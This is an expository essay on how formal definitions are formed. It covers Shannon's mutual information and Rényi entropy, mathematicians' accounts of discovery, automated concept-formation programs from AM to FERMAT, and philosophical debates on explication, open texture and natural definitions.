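The amount of information that gets through a channel is harder to define when the channel makes errors, because a count of the digits that arrive correctly includes those that are correct by chance. Shannon considered a source that sends 1,000 binary digits per second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, over a line that changes one digit in a hundred at random. Counting the correct digits gives 990 bits per second. If the noise is so bad that the received digits are unrelated to the ones sent, about half will still be correct, and the count gives 500 bits per second, although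 the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

This definition doesn't account for the receiver not knowing which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty the receiver still has about each sent digit after seeing the received one. With one error in a hundred, this uncertainty is H(0.99, 0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit, which leaves 919 bits per second. With the useless line, it is one bit per digit, which leaves zero bits per second.

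Shannon again supported the definition with theorems. Suppose an observer sees both what was sent and what arrived, and tells the receiver about the errors over a separate line. The receiver can correct nearly all of them if that line has a capacity of 81 bits per second, but not if its capacity is smaller. Shannon also proved that with a suitable code, one can send information over the noisy line at any rate below 919 bits per second with as few errors as one likes. He noted that one would instead expect the rate to fall towards zero along with the errors, because of the repetition needed to reduce them.

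Shannon's quantity is now called *mutual information*. For any two variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X once we know Y, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Correlation, the usual statistical measure of how two variables are related, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they follow a straight line. It can miss a relation completely. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Correlation is 0 when the average of XY equals the product of the averages of X and Y. Here XY = X³, and X³ and X both average 0, so the correlation is 0. Yet X determines Y exactly, so knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, and the mutual information equals H(Y). Since Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, this is 0.918 bits.

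Correlation also depends on the numbers we attach to the cases. If we relabel the middle value of X as 5 and leave Y unchanged, the correlation changes from 0 to −0.94, while the mutual information stays the same. But mutual information doesn't show whether Y tends to rise or fall as X rises, so it can't replace correlation when we want to know that. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, uses mutual information as an example of a True Name, his term for a formal definition that still fits the concept when someone optimises hard against it.

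### Weakening the splitting rule

In *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), Alfréd Rényi examined how much of Shannon's result depends on the splitting rule. He started from D. K. Fadeev's simpler set of requirements: the order of the probabilities must not matter, H(p, 1 − p) must change continuously with p, H(½, ½) must be 1, and a version of the splitting rule must hold. Rényi then replaced the splitting rule with *additivity*, the requirement that the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their separate entropies.

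Additivity is easy to accept. Shannon himself had remarked that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. But it applies only to independent choices, while the splitting rule also covers cases where the first choice determines whether we make a second one. Rényi found that many measures meet the weaker requirements, including

Hα = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ (p₁ᵅ + p₂ᵅ + … + pₙᵅ)

for every positive α other than 1. As α approaches 1, Hα approaches Shannon's entropy. According to Prefetch's *Rényi entropy*, setting α = 0 gives Hartley's measure. The table applies three members of the family to Shannon's example.

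| Measure | H(½, ⅓, ⅙) | H(½, ½) + ½ H(⅔, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley (α = 0) | 1.585 | 1.500 |
| Shannon (α → 1) | 1.459 | 1.459 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 |

Rényi traced the difference to the kind of average each measure uses. An event of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of information, and Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of these amounts. An exponential average, which gives extra weight to either the large or the small amounts depending on α, produces the other members of the family. Rényi also studied the information gained when new evidence replaces one set of probabilities with another. For this quantity, he proved that under similar requirements only ordinary and exponential averages are compatible with additivity.

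Rényi saw the choice between measures as an advantage when proving theorems about probability, because the measure with α = 2 is sometimes easier to work with than Shannon's. It also has a simple meaning, since 2 to the power −H₂ is the probability that two independent draws agree. The encyclopedia article *Renyi entropies* notes that the stronger properties of Shannon's measure make it possible to define conditional and mutual information, and that these properties may be very important or entirely unimportant in other applications. Additivity alone does not settle the choice between measures, but for an engineer who wants to keep the average number of digits low, the coding theorem settles it in favour of Shannon's.

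### Continuous quantities

Shannon's three requirements concern a finite list of events, but a voltage or a length can take infinitely many values. The last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in October 1948, treats these cases by dividing the range into many small regions and letting their size shrink. Shannon wrote that most of the quantities then approach the proper values for the continuous case, but with "a few new effects".

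Entropy is hard to apply to continuous quantities because it grows without limit as we measure them more precisely. Suppose a point is equally likely to lie anywhere on a one-metre line. If we divide the line into 1,024 equal parts, finding out which part contains the point gives 10 bits. Each time we halve the parts, we add another bit.

The usual continuous formula avoids this by replacing the probabilities with a density p(x) and the sum with an integral:

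h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

For a point spread evenly over a length a, this gives log₂ a. The one-metre line therefore has h = 0 if we measure in metres and h = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 in centimetres. A half-metre line, measured in metres, has h = −1, although an amount of uncertainty should not be negative. The formula looks like Shannon's, but his theorem does not apply to it.

Mutual information does not depend on the units of measurement, although the entropy of a continuous signal does. Changing the unit of X from metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits to both h(X) and h(X, Y), so the mutual information, h(X) + h(Y) − h(X, Y), stays the same. An engineer can therefore say how many bits a continuous signal conveys about what was sent.

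## How mathematicians describe reaching a concept, from 1908 on

Published papers usually give the finished definition and leave out the search for it. Shannon, for example, states his three requirements but not how he chose them. Most of what we know about the search comes from mathematicians describing their own work, though researchers have since added studies of students and experiments with computer programs.

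### Four accounts by mathematicians

Henri Poincaré gave the most famous account in 1908, describing work he had done around 1880. He had spent a fortnight trying to prove that there could be no functions like the ones he later named Fuchsian. Fuchsian functions keep the same value under a large family of transformations of the variable, much as the sine does when one adds 2π. He tried many combinations for an hour or two every day, without success. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of such functions exists. Some time later, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once but checked it only when he got home. As in Lakatos's examples, he attempted a proof before he had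 the definition.

Jacques Hadamard asked other mathematicians how they worked and published the results in 1945. He divided discovery into conscious preparation, a period away from the problem, a sudden insight, and checking. Most of the mathematicians said they thought in vague pictures rather than words. Albert Einstein replied that the elements of his thought were visual and sometimes muscular, and he had to search for words afterwards.

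George Pólya's 1954 book on plausible reasoning is more explicit about examples. He starts with 3 + 7 = 10, 3 + 17 = 20 and 13 + 17 = 30. In each case an even number is the sum of two odd primes, which suggests Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is such a sum. Pólya could test the conjecture but not prove it. It holds for small numbers such as 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. It also holds for 60, which is 7 + 53, although 3 + 57 and 5 + 55 fail because 57 and 55 are not prime. He gave a successful test more weight the less it resembled the earlier ones.

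In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston asked how people understand mathematics and used the derivative, the rate at which a function changes at a point, as his example. He listed seven ways to think of it: a ratio of infinitely small changes, a set of rules for formulas, a statement with ε and δ, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation, and what one sees by zooming in on the graph. He remembered learning each as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. He wrote that the differences start to disappear once someone turns each way of thinking into an exact definition.

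They all give 6 for x² at x = 3. The rule for powers gives 2x, which is 6 when x = 3. A car that has gone t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t = 3. Since (3 + h)² = 9 + 6h + h², the line 9 + 6h, which has slope 6, differs from x² by only h² at x = 3 + h.

The ways of thinking about the derivative can give different results on harder functions. The graph of |x|, the size of x without its sign, has a corner at 0 that looks the same at every magnification, so it has no derivative there. For Darboux's function x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, the rules for differentiating formulas give an expression that has no value at 0. But within 0.001 of that point the graph stays within 0.000001 of the horizontal axis, so under a microscope it looks flat and the derivative is 0.

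This example follows a sequence that the four accounts partly share: collect examples and near-misses, find what the examples have in common, try a statement, and test it on an extreme case. Pólya describes nearly all of this sequence. Poincaré collected cases during his fortnight of failed combinations, and on the omnibus he saw what two subjects had in common. Hadamard's stages concern when ideas arrive more than how people use examples. Thurston adds that a concept can be in use for some time before it has a convenient definition. The word "group" replaced "a system of substitutions satisfying" certain conditions, and "manifold" replaced a long sentence about coordinates and ten determinants. He thought such names made experts' insights much easier to pass on, though they may not have given the experts any new ones.

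### Why these accounts are weak evidence

Poincaré was describing events from nearly thirty years before. He and the other three had also succeeded, and nobody collected similar accounts from people who felt suddenly certain and turned out to be wrong. Poincaré admitted that this sometimes happened to him, especially with ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston described mathematics as he did partly to answer a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but thought his analysis might fit other sciences better, because those have weaker tools for establishing that a result is reliable. *Mathematical Illustration* also acknowledges following the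 common habit of telling such stories through famous names, including Poincaré, Hadamard and Thurston.

Studies of ordinary students avoid some of these problems. Besides the tests described earlier, Tall and Vinner asked 70 first-year university students, all with high grades in school mathematics, to explain why (x³ − 1)/(x − 1) has the limit 3 as x approaches 1, and then to give the definition of a limit.

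| Definition given | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with ε and δ or similar | 4 | 14 |
| In terms of motion ("f(x) approaches c") | 27 | 4 |

The other 21 gave no definition. In the worked example, 54 of the 70 relied on the idea of motion, including 11 of the 18 who had attempted a formal definition. Few of these students could recite the definition correctly. Nearly all the final-year students accepted the false theorem, which is stronger evidence that people who have worked with a definition still judge by a picture.

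People who picture a limit as motion often think that a sequence never reaches its limit. Tall and Vinner took four students who believed this and showed them a sequence whose odd terms are all 0 and whose even terms shrink towards 0. The students insisted that it was two sequences, much as Jonquières had said that the hollow cube was two polyhedra. Their textbook examples had mostly been sequences that have a simple formula and whose terms never equal the limit.

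Tall and Vinner used questionnaires and had no comparison group, so they could not show which kind of teaching produces which picture. Their students were also learning a concept that other people had already defined. But the results show how strongly people hold on to a picture formed from well-behaved examples, and that is a good reason to include the last step in the sequence.

### AM and HR

With a program, researchers don't have to rely on memory. They can inspect each step and run the search again with a part removed.

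Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 rules of thumb. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* explains that the program kept a list of small tasks in order of priority, each with reasons for doing it. One task was to generalise the concept of a prime number, because it had proved so useful. In an hour AM produced hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes.

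AM then ran out of productive ideas. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, recall that the cause first seemed to be AM's inability to invent new rules of thumb for the fields it reached. They came to think that much of its success had depended on Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. Many mathematical concepts are very short programs in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another meaningful concept. For instance, a program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first members are equal and that the remaining lists are equal. If we delete the first check, the program tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the concept of number.

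Lenat's next program, Eurisko, worked in other subjects, and for these he had to design a language with the same property. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credits Lenat with discovering that such programs need a close connection between the form of an expression and its meaning. So part of AM's mathematical knowledge was in its language before the search began. Haase also notes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM.

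Simon Colton began a successor, HR, as a doctoral student in 1996. In *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020), one of his supervisors remembers advising him to avoid number theory because people had studied the subject for thousands of years. Colton ignored the advice, and HR made several discoveries in number theory.

HR built concepts with a few general rules. Suppose it starts with multiplication. One rule turns "x times z is y" into "there is some z such that x times z is y", which means that x divides y. Another counts the numbers that divide y. A third fixes this count at 2, which gives the primes. Since most combinations of rules produce uninteresting concepts, HR also scored each concept, for example by how few steps it took to build or how often later definitions used it.

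### Programs from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) kept HR's approach but had a language model write the scoring program. The system, FERMAT, has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. The language model repeatedly rewrites the scoring programs, and the system keeps those that help it find more items on a fixed list. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for finite fields, which uses a number system with 27 elements, has 67 items. The method has two versions, FunSearch and EvoAbstract, and EvoAbstract also saves useful pieces of code for later programs. The table gives the average number of items found in a one-minute run.

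| Starting point | Random choices | Best HR score | FunSearch | EvoAbstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and "add 1" | 4.7 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Basic arithmetic | 4.4 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Finite field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

Starting from zero and "add 1", the system reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. It found few of the conjectures on the list. The learned scores clearly beat HR's when the search started from arithmetic and when it worked in the finite field. EvoAbstract's small lead over FunSearch is weak evidence that it is better, because its results varied widely over only four attempts. The search used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might do better.

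The scoring programs improved by finding items on the textbook list, so the results don't show that they would recognise a good concept nobody has defined. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, did not reward their program for finding particular concepts. Their task came from the history of Euler's formula. In Poincaré's proof, the picture frame had two more independent loops than independent face boundaries. Mathematicians now call this difference the first Betti number, b₁, which is 0 for a sphere. The program had to find a statement connecting b₁ with V − E + F, such as "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F = 2".

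The system has two parts. One combines numbers describing the surfaces into conjectures, and the other changes which surfaces the first is given, so that the first may encounter counterexamples. The first part gets a large reward when an automatic prover proves its conjecture and a small one for longer statements. The second part loses when the first succeeds, and the system has no other measure of how interesting a conjecture is.

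On spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces, the full system produced a statement of the required kind, and no reduced version did. Of the full system's proven statements, 12.7% contained b₁ or V − E + F, compared with 5.9% without the second part and 7.0% without the reward for proof. The conjecturing part alone, with no learning, made 750 statements and never used either concept. These comparisons support the view that proof attempts and counterexamples help to produce concepts. However, V − E + F appeared in about 2.4% of all statements whether or not the system had the second part or the reward for proof.

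Aggarwal and colleagues' program has a problem similar to AM's with Lisp. It was given the number of independent loops and the number of independent face boundaries, so it needed only one subtraction to get b₁. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that describing surfaces by algebra was a breakthrough, and that their experiments may not fully control for this. Their results and those of Tsoukalas and colleagues don't show which system is better, because the tasks were different.

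Provability alone is also a poor guide to whether a statement is interesting. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes in its survey of AI for formal mathematics that a valid statement may still be useless or already known. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests ranking new theorems by how much they would shorten the existing body of proofs.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared several measures with mathematicians' choices. One test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs whose contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results. A weighted combination of features, such as the lengths of the statement and the proof, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in 78% of pairs from the same field. A language model given only the statements was right in 76% of pairs, and the ratio of proof length to statement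 length in 69%. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the combined score.

The same weights worked nearly as well for theorems that people had listed as important or given names, so mathematicians' judgements of interest seem to have much in common. But Gangloff studied only theorems, and many of the features come from their proofs, which definitions don't have.

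## What philosophers since 1945 have asked of a formal definition

A formal definition can be right or wrong only if the intuitive concept already determines exactly which cases it covers. If the concept leaves some cases open, whoever writes the definition has to decide them, and needs reasons beyond the concept itself for those decisions. Philosophers since 1945 have disagreed about which of these situations mathematicians and scientists are usually in, and so about what to require of a definition.

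### Carnap's explication

In his 1950 book on probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. The first step is to say informally, with examples, which uses of the old concept the new one is meant to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it applies to sentences but not as it is used in "true friend".

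Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria:

- *similarity*: people can use it in most cases where they used the old one;
- *exactness*: it has explicit rules of use that connect it to other exact concepts;
- *fruitfulness*: it helps people state many general laws or theorems;
- *simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

All four requirements are matters of degree, and Carnap allowed large departures from similarity. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales. Zoologists could have chosen a concept closer to ordinary use, but they adopted a narrower one that excludes whales because many more generalizations hold for cold-blooded animals with gills than for everything that swims.

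His other example moves from "warm", which only sorts things into two groups, to "warmer than", which puts them in order, to temperature, which gives each a number. Physicists can use these numbers to state laws about how much a gas expands when heated. Thermometer readings sometimes conflict with how warm things feel. A metal door handle feels colder than the wooden door, though both are at the same temperature, and in physics we trust the thermometer.

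Explication can also show that one word covers two concepts, as happened with "continuous". Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and two principles about this seem plausible:

- evidence confirms any hypothesis from which it follows;
- evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.

In 1945 Carl Hempel pointed out that two principles of confirmation together lead to the absurd result that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. The first is that evidence confirms any hypothesis it follows from. The second is that evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis. If E is any evidence and H is any unrelated hypothesis, E follows from "E and H", so by the first principle E confirms "E and H". H also follows from "E and H", so by the second principle E confirms H.

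Carnap's solution uses probabilities. E *absolutely* confirms H if H is probable given E, say above 50%. E *incrementally* confirms H if E makes H more probable. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads, and a coin picked at random lands heads. The probability that it has two heads rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, so the result confirms this incrementally but not absolutely. Suppose instead that you hold one of 1,000 lottery tickets, of which one wins, and you learn that 900 of the others have lost. The probability that yours will lose falls from 99.9% to 99%, so the news confirms that it will lose absolutely but not incrementally.

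The first principle holds for incremental confirmation (leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1), and the second holds for absolute confirmation. Neither concept satisfies both principles, so Hempel's argument no longer works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap admitted that he had also confused the two concepts in parts of the book's first edition.

### Strawson's objection

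In 1963 the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a puzzling concept is "to change the subject" rather than solve the puzzle. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so we should expect them to disappear when we express ourselves more exactly. He also saw no sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages, since scientific terms had become exact gradually. De Benedetto (2023) emphasises another part of the reply, that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task. Temperature is the right concept for predicting when water will boil, but it doesn't explain why a bath at 20 degrees feels colder than a room at 20 degrees.

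This is a good answer to Hempel's puzzle, which came from treating two concepts as one. It is less convincing when someone needs the original concept for a purpose the new one doesn't serve. For example, a person may ask whether a company is an agent in order to decide whether to blame it. A definition designed to predict the company's behaviour could be exact and fruitful without helping them decide.

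Carnap knew of an older puzzle, the paradox of analysis, from a 1942 exchange between C. H. Langford and G. E. Moore. An analysis seems to tell us nothing new if it expresses the same concept as the original, and seems to be wrong if it expresses a different one. Carnap avoided this by asking only for similarity, but the difficulty returns as a conflict between two of his criteria. A formal definition can teach us more the further it departs from the intuitive concept, but we then have less reason to call it a definition of that concept. This conflict is known as the paradox of adequate formalization.

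Aristotle's logic shows what such a departure can leave out. Greek debaters used every sort of argument, including analogies and examples. Aristotle defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity from its assumptions, which left out analogies. His formal system covered only arguments with two premises of forms such as "all A are B" and "some A are not B". These restrictions let him go through the possible pairs of premises and determine which yield a conclusion.

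But "paradox" may be too strong a word. A definition can be informative without changing which cases a concept covers, because it can let people prove new things about those cases. As far as anyone knows, Turing's machines compute exactly the functions that people can compute by rule, yet his definition made it possible to prove that no procedure solves Hilbert's problem.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

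Carnap thought that one cannot decide exactly whether an explication is right or wrong. He asked instead whether a solution is "more satisfactory than another one" (quoted in Sereni). In 1967 Georg Kreisel described a case where it seems possible to decide exactly.

His example was logical validity. Intuitively, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever the argument is about. Logicians have two formal definitions. Under the first, an argument is valid if its conclusion can be derived from its premises by certain fixed rules. Under the second, it is valid if its conclusion is true in every *model* where its premises are true. A model is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the argument's non-logical words.

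The definition by models has a possible gap. In standard set theory no set contains all sets, so the universe of all sets is too big to be a model. An argument about all sets could therefore preserve truth in every model and still lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

Kreisel closed this gap for first-order logic in three steps:

1. If an argument is provable, it is valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth whatever the subject.
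2. If an argument is valid, it passes the test in every model, because a model where it failed would be a counterexample to its validity.
3. If an argument passes the test in every model, it is provable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

So the valid arguments are the provable ones, and also the ones that hold in every model. This is called a *squeezing argument* because it traps the intuitive concept between two formal ones that pick out the same arguments. It answers Kreisel's own worry about computability, that several definitions might agree because they share an error. Here the first two steps, which involve the intuitive concept, rely only on claims about it that hardly anyone would deny.

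The argument needs a completeness theorem, which stronger logics lack. An inference can have infinitely many premises: there is at least one star, at least two stars, at least three, and so on. It follows that there are infinitely many stars. Any proof uses only finitely many of the premises, and if the largest number among those is a million, they would all be true in a universe with exactly a million stars. So no sound proof can reach the conclusion. First-order logic cannot express this conclusion in a sentence, but stronger logics can, and in them the two formal concepts differ.

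Peter Smith objected in 2011 that the concept in Kreisel's squeezing argument was already fairly refined. Many people would say that "the ball is coloured" follows from "the ball is red", but this depends on what "red" means and not on the argument's form. On Smith's view, someone has to choose which kind of "following" to study before Kreisel's proof can start. Kreisel still proved something about a concept that had no formal definition. A similar argument for agency would need one condition that everyone accepts as sufficient for being an agent, another that everyone accepts as necessary, and a proof that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one.

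### Open texture

In a 1945 paper, Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Vienna Circle, imagined that the cat next door grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after it has certainly died. He asked whether it would still be a cat. Past use of the word doesn't settle this, because nobody had needed an answer. Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over actual piles of sand, and we could fix this by agreeing on a number of grains. Open texture remains even after such agreements, since no list of rules anticipates everything that might happen. Waismann thought that mathematics was free of it, and wrote that the description of a triangle is complete once we give its three sides.

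In 2006 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued that mathematical concepts can have open texture too. He used the example of polyhedra, since earlier use of the word had not settled whether a cube with a cavity is one. He argued that "computable" also had open texture until the 1930s. In his view, logicians sharpened the concept as they worked on it, rather than discovering a boundary that already existed.

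The limits on a person's time and paper illustrate his point. The value A(4, 3) of Ackermann's function is definite, but writing it out would take far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Logicians call the function computable because they ignore such limits. Someone in 1930 could reasonably have used "computable" only for what people can compute in practice, and computer scientists later introduced separate definitions for that.

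According to the philosopher Hao Wang, Gödel thought the opposite, that the sharp concept had existed from the start and people had just not perceived it clearly, as when someone sees an animal first from far away and then close up.

The agreement between Church's, Turing's and Post's definitions gives Gödel's view some support. If the meaning of "computable" had been unsettled in many ways, we would expect people working separately to have settled it differently, as they did with "random". But all three men ignored limits on time and paper. Their agreement shows that little was left to decide once they had made that choice, but not that the earlier concept required it. So Shapiro seems right that the word's meaning was not fully settled before the 1930s.

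### Natural definitions

Jamie Tappenden argues in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that when mathematicians have some freedom in how to sharpen a concept, they often have better reasons than convenience for their choice. His simplest example is the prime numbers.

Schools usually define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Another definition says that a whole number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product b × c, it divides b or c. By this definition 6 is not prime, because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 but neither 4 nor 9. For ordinary whole numbers, both definitions give the same primes: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

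They come apart in larger number systems. Take all numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. In this system

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

So 2 divides the product on the right. It divides neither factor, because half of 1 + √−5 is not in the system, and therefore 2 is not prime by the second definition.

But 2 still meets the school definition, if we ignore minus signs. To check this, let the size of a + b√−5 be a² + 5b². When we multiply two numbers, their sizes multiply. Since 2 has size 4, any factor of it other than ±1 and ±2 would have size 2, and no whole numbers a and b give a² + 5b² = 2.

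Algebraic number theorists reserve the word "prime" for the second definition and call numbers that meet the first "irreducible". According to Tappenden, they do this because the most significant facts about primes depend on the second property. One such fact is that an ordinary whole number has only one factorisation into primes. If a number had two factorisations, each prime in one would divide some prime in the other, and so be equal to it. In the larger system this reasoning fails for 2, and 6 has two different factorisations.

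The school definition thus picked out the right ordinary numbers but not the property that explains how primes behave. Tappenden thinks it matters little whether we say the meaning of "prime" changed or mathematicians found out what primes are. Either way, they knew more afterwards. The example partly answers Strawson, because changing the definition helped explain the facts people were originally interested in.

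Tappenden's other main case is the Legendre symbol. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol of a whole number n is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and −1 if no square does. For p = 7, squares leave the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the symbol is 1 for n = 2 and −1 for n = 3. This case looks much more like a mere convenience than the first, because the definition seems only to combine three cases in one symbol and so shorten the statements of theorems.

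Yet the Legendre symbol of a product is the product of its factors' symbols. For p = 7, both 3 and 5 have the value −1, and 15, which leaves remainder 1, has the value 1. Mathematicians also spent nearly two centuries generalising a theorem about which primes are square remainders of which others. The result, Artin's reciprocity law, is about a much more general function, of which the Legendre symbol is a special case. Tappenden concludes that whether a definition is artificial is a mathematical question. We can't tell from the wording, but mathematicians can find out by proving theorems.

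The answer may take a long time, though. The case for the Legendre symbol depends on theorems that nobody had when Legendre introduced it, so this way of judging definitions is of limited use in a field where researchers are still looking for the first important theorems.

### Four kinds of justification

In a 2009 paper, Charlotte Werndl asked what reasons mathematicians give to justify their definitions. She studied definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the study of how systems that follow a fixed rule behave over long periods. These definitions apply to whole systems, unlike those of Church, Schnorr and Martin-Löf, which apply to sequences.

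Lakatos had described definitions whose conditions come from a proof. Werndl found three other common kinds of justification:

- *natural-world justification*: the definition captures an informal idea that is valuable for describing or understanding nature;
- *condition justification*: the definition is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already considered valuable;
- *redundancy justification*: the definition drops a requirement that turned out to be unnecessary in an accepted one.

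The concept of *mixing* shows how an idea about nature can lead to a definition. If we stir a drop of dye into a glass of water for long enough, every part of the water ends up with about the same concentration of dye. A system is mixing if, for any two regions A and B, the probability of starting in A and being in B after n steps approaches the probability of A times the probability of B as n grows.

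For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at each step and its whole part is dropped. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point. The number starts in the lower half if its first digit is 0, and it is there again after n steps if digit n + 1 is 0. Both happen with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so knowing which half the number started in doesn't help predict which half it is in later. By contrast, when a circle is turned by a fixed angle at each step, a half-circle keeps its shape and repeatedly returns to nearly its starting position. At those steps, the probability that a point started in the half-circle and is in it again is close to 1/2 rather than 1/4.

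*Weak mixing* requires only that the difference between the two probabilities shrinks to zero on average over time. This relaxation is interesting, even if it looks arbitrary, because it is equivalent to a condition that Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann singled out in 1932. Under their condition, no quantity apart from constants gets multiplied by the same number at every step. The turning circle has such a quantity, the position of a point written as a complex number, which works like the hand of a clock. A system is weakly mixing exactly when it has no clock of this kind.

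A theorem can show that part of a definition is redundant. For systems that change continuously and that we observe at regular intervals, one of the strongest definitions of randomness requires the observed system to be equivalent to a series of independent trials, like coin tosses, whatever the interval. In the 1970s Donald Ornstein proved that if this is true for one interval, it is true for all of them, so the definition needs to mention only one.

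Werndl criticizes Lakatos for overlooking how many kinds of justification can be reasonable and how they work together, since a single definition may have more than one. Her evidence comes from one branch of mathematics, and the reasons people give in print may differ from the ones that first led them to a definition. Her list is still useful for agency because it allows for definitions that don't begin with a theorem. Biologists and engineers already find it helpful to describe some systems as pursuing goals, so a definition of agency could have a natural-world justification long before anyone has a proof that needs it.

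### One right definition or several

Whether a concept has a single correct definition is still unsettled, even for the concept of number. Frege's followers say that two collections have the same number of members if we can pair off their members with none left over. By that rule there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, but more real numbers than either. Sereni describes an alternative, based on work by Giuseppe Peano, that gives every infinite collection the same number. The two rules agree on all finite collections, and the usual laws of arithmetic follow from both, so we can't use ordinary counting or arithmetic to decide which is right.

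One response is that there is a single intuitive concept of number and that further analysis will favour one rule. Another is that the concept is only a sort of outline, which several definitions may legitimately fill in. Someone who follows Carnap would compare the rules by how well they serve a given purpose and would not expect to find a single best one. Sereni thinks that Carnap's approach can account for how rival formal theories of one informal concept have developed, such as the different systems of axioms for sets.

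Writing about mathematical physics, Klaas Landsman argues in *Rigour from rules* that definitions are hypothetical. They come out of experience and earlier theory, so they are not arbitrary, but they are not true or necessary either. Once physicists adopt a definition, it governs how they use the term.

Landsman starts from Vincent Coumans's list of five things that definitions do in mathematics. They abbreviate, organise a text, supply what a step in a proof needs, capture the essence of an earlier idea, or give a fruitful new view of a concept. Landsman adds a sixth, making clear what is implicit in our empirical judgements and practices.

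His example is the concept of a black hole, which combines two ideas. The "black" part is a horizon, the boundary of the region from which light can escape to infinity. The "hole" is a singularity. After many attempts, physicists came to define a singularity as a path of light or matter that breaks off and cannot be continued. With these definitions, they can check any solution of Einstein's equations for a black hole. Karl Schwarzschild's solution has one, and the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity does not.

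These definitions rely on general relativity, which already specifies what spacetime and light rays are. Landsman thinks such basic terms get their meaning from the whole theory in which they occur, much as David Hilbert held that the axioms of geometry together define "point" and "line". Researchers who want to define agency have no established theory to supply their basic terms, so they have to choose whether to start from feedback, preferences, prediction or causes. A disagreement about the definition may be a disagreement about which of these to take as basic.

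## Knowledge and causation, 1963 to 2015: definitions revised case by case

Philosophers who try to define knowledge rely on examples, because they have had no theorem to repair and few agreed requirements to start from. One person proposes a definition, another describes a case where it gives the wrong answer, and a third revises it. *How to vindicate the armchair* (Andow, 2020) quotes the philosopher Michael Strevens, who jokes that the number of rounds depends on the journal's page limit. Definitions of causation have been revised in much the same way, although computer scientists gave this work a mathematical language.

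### Gettier's job applicants

By the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers had proposed versions of the same definition. A person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true;
- S believes that P;
- S is justified in believing that P.

The first condition is necessary because people can have good reasons for a false belief. The third excludes lucky guesses. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) notes that Plato seems to consider a similar definition in the *Theaetetus*. The paper is less than three pages long and gives two counterexamples to the definition.

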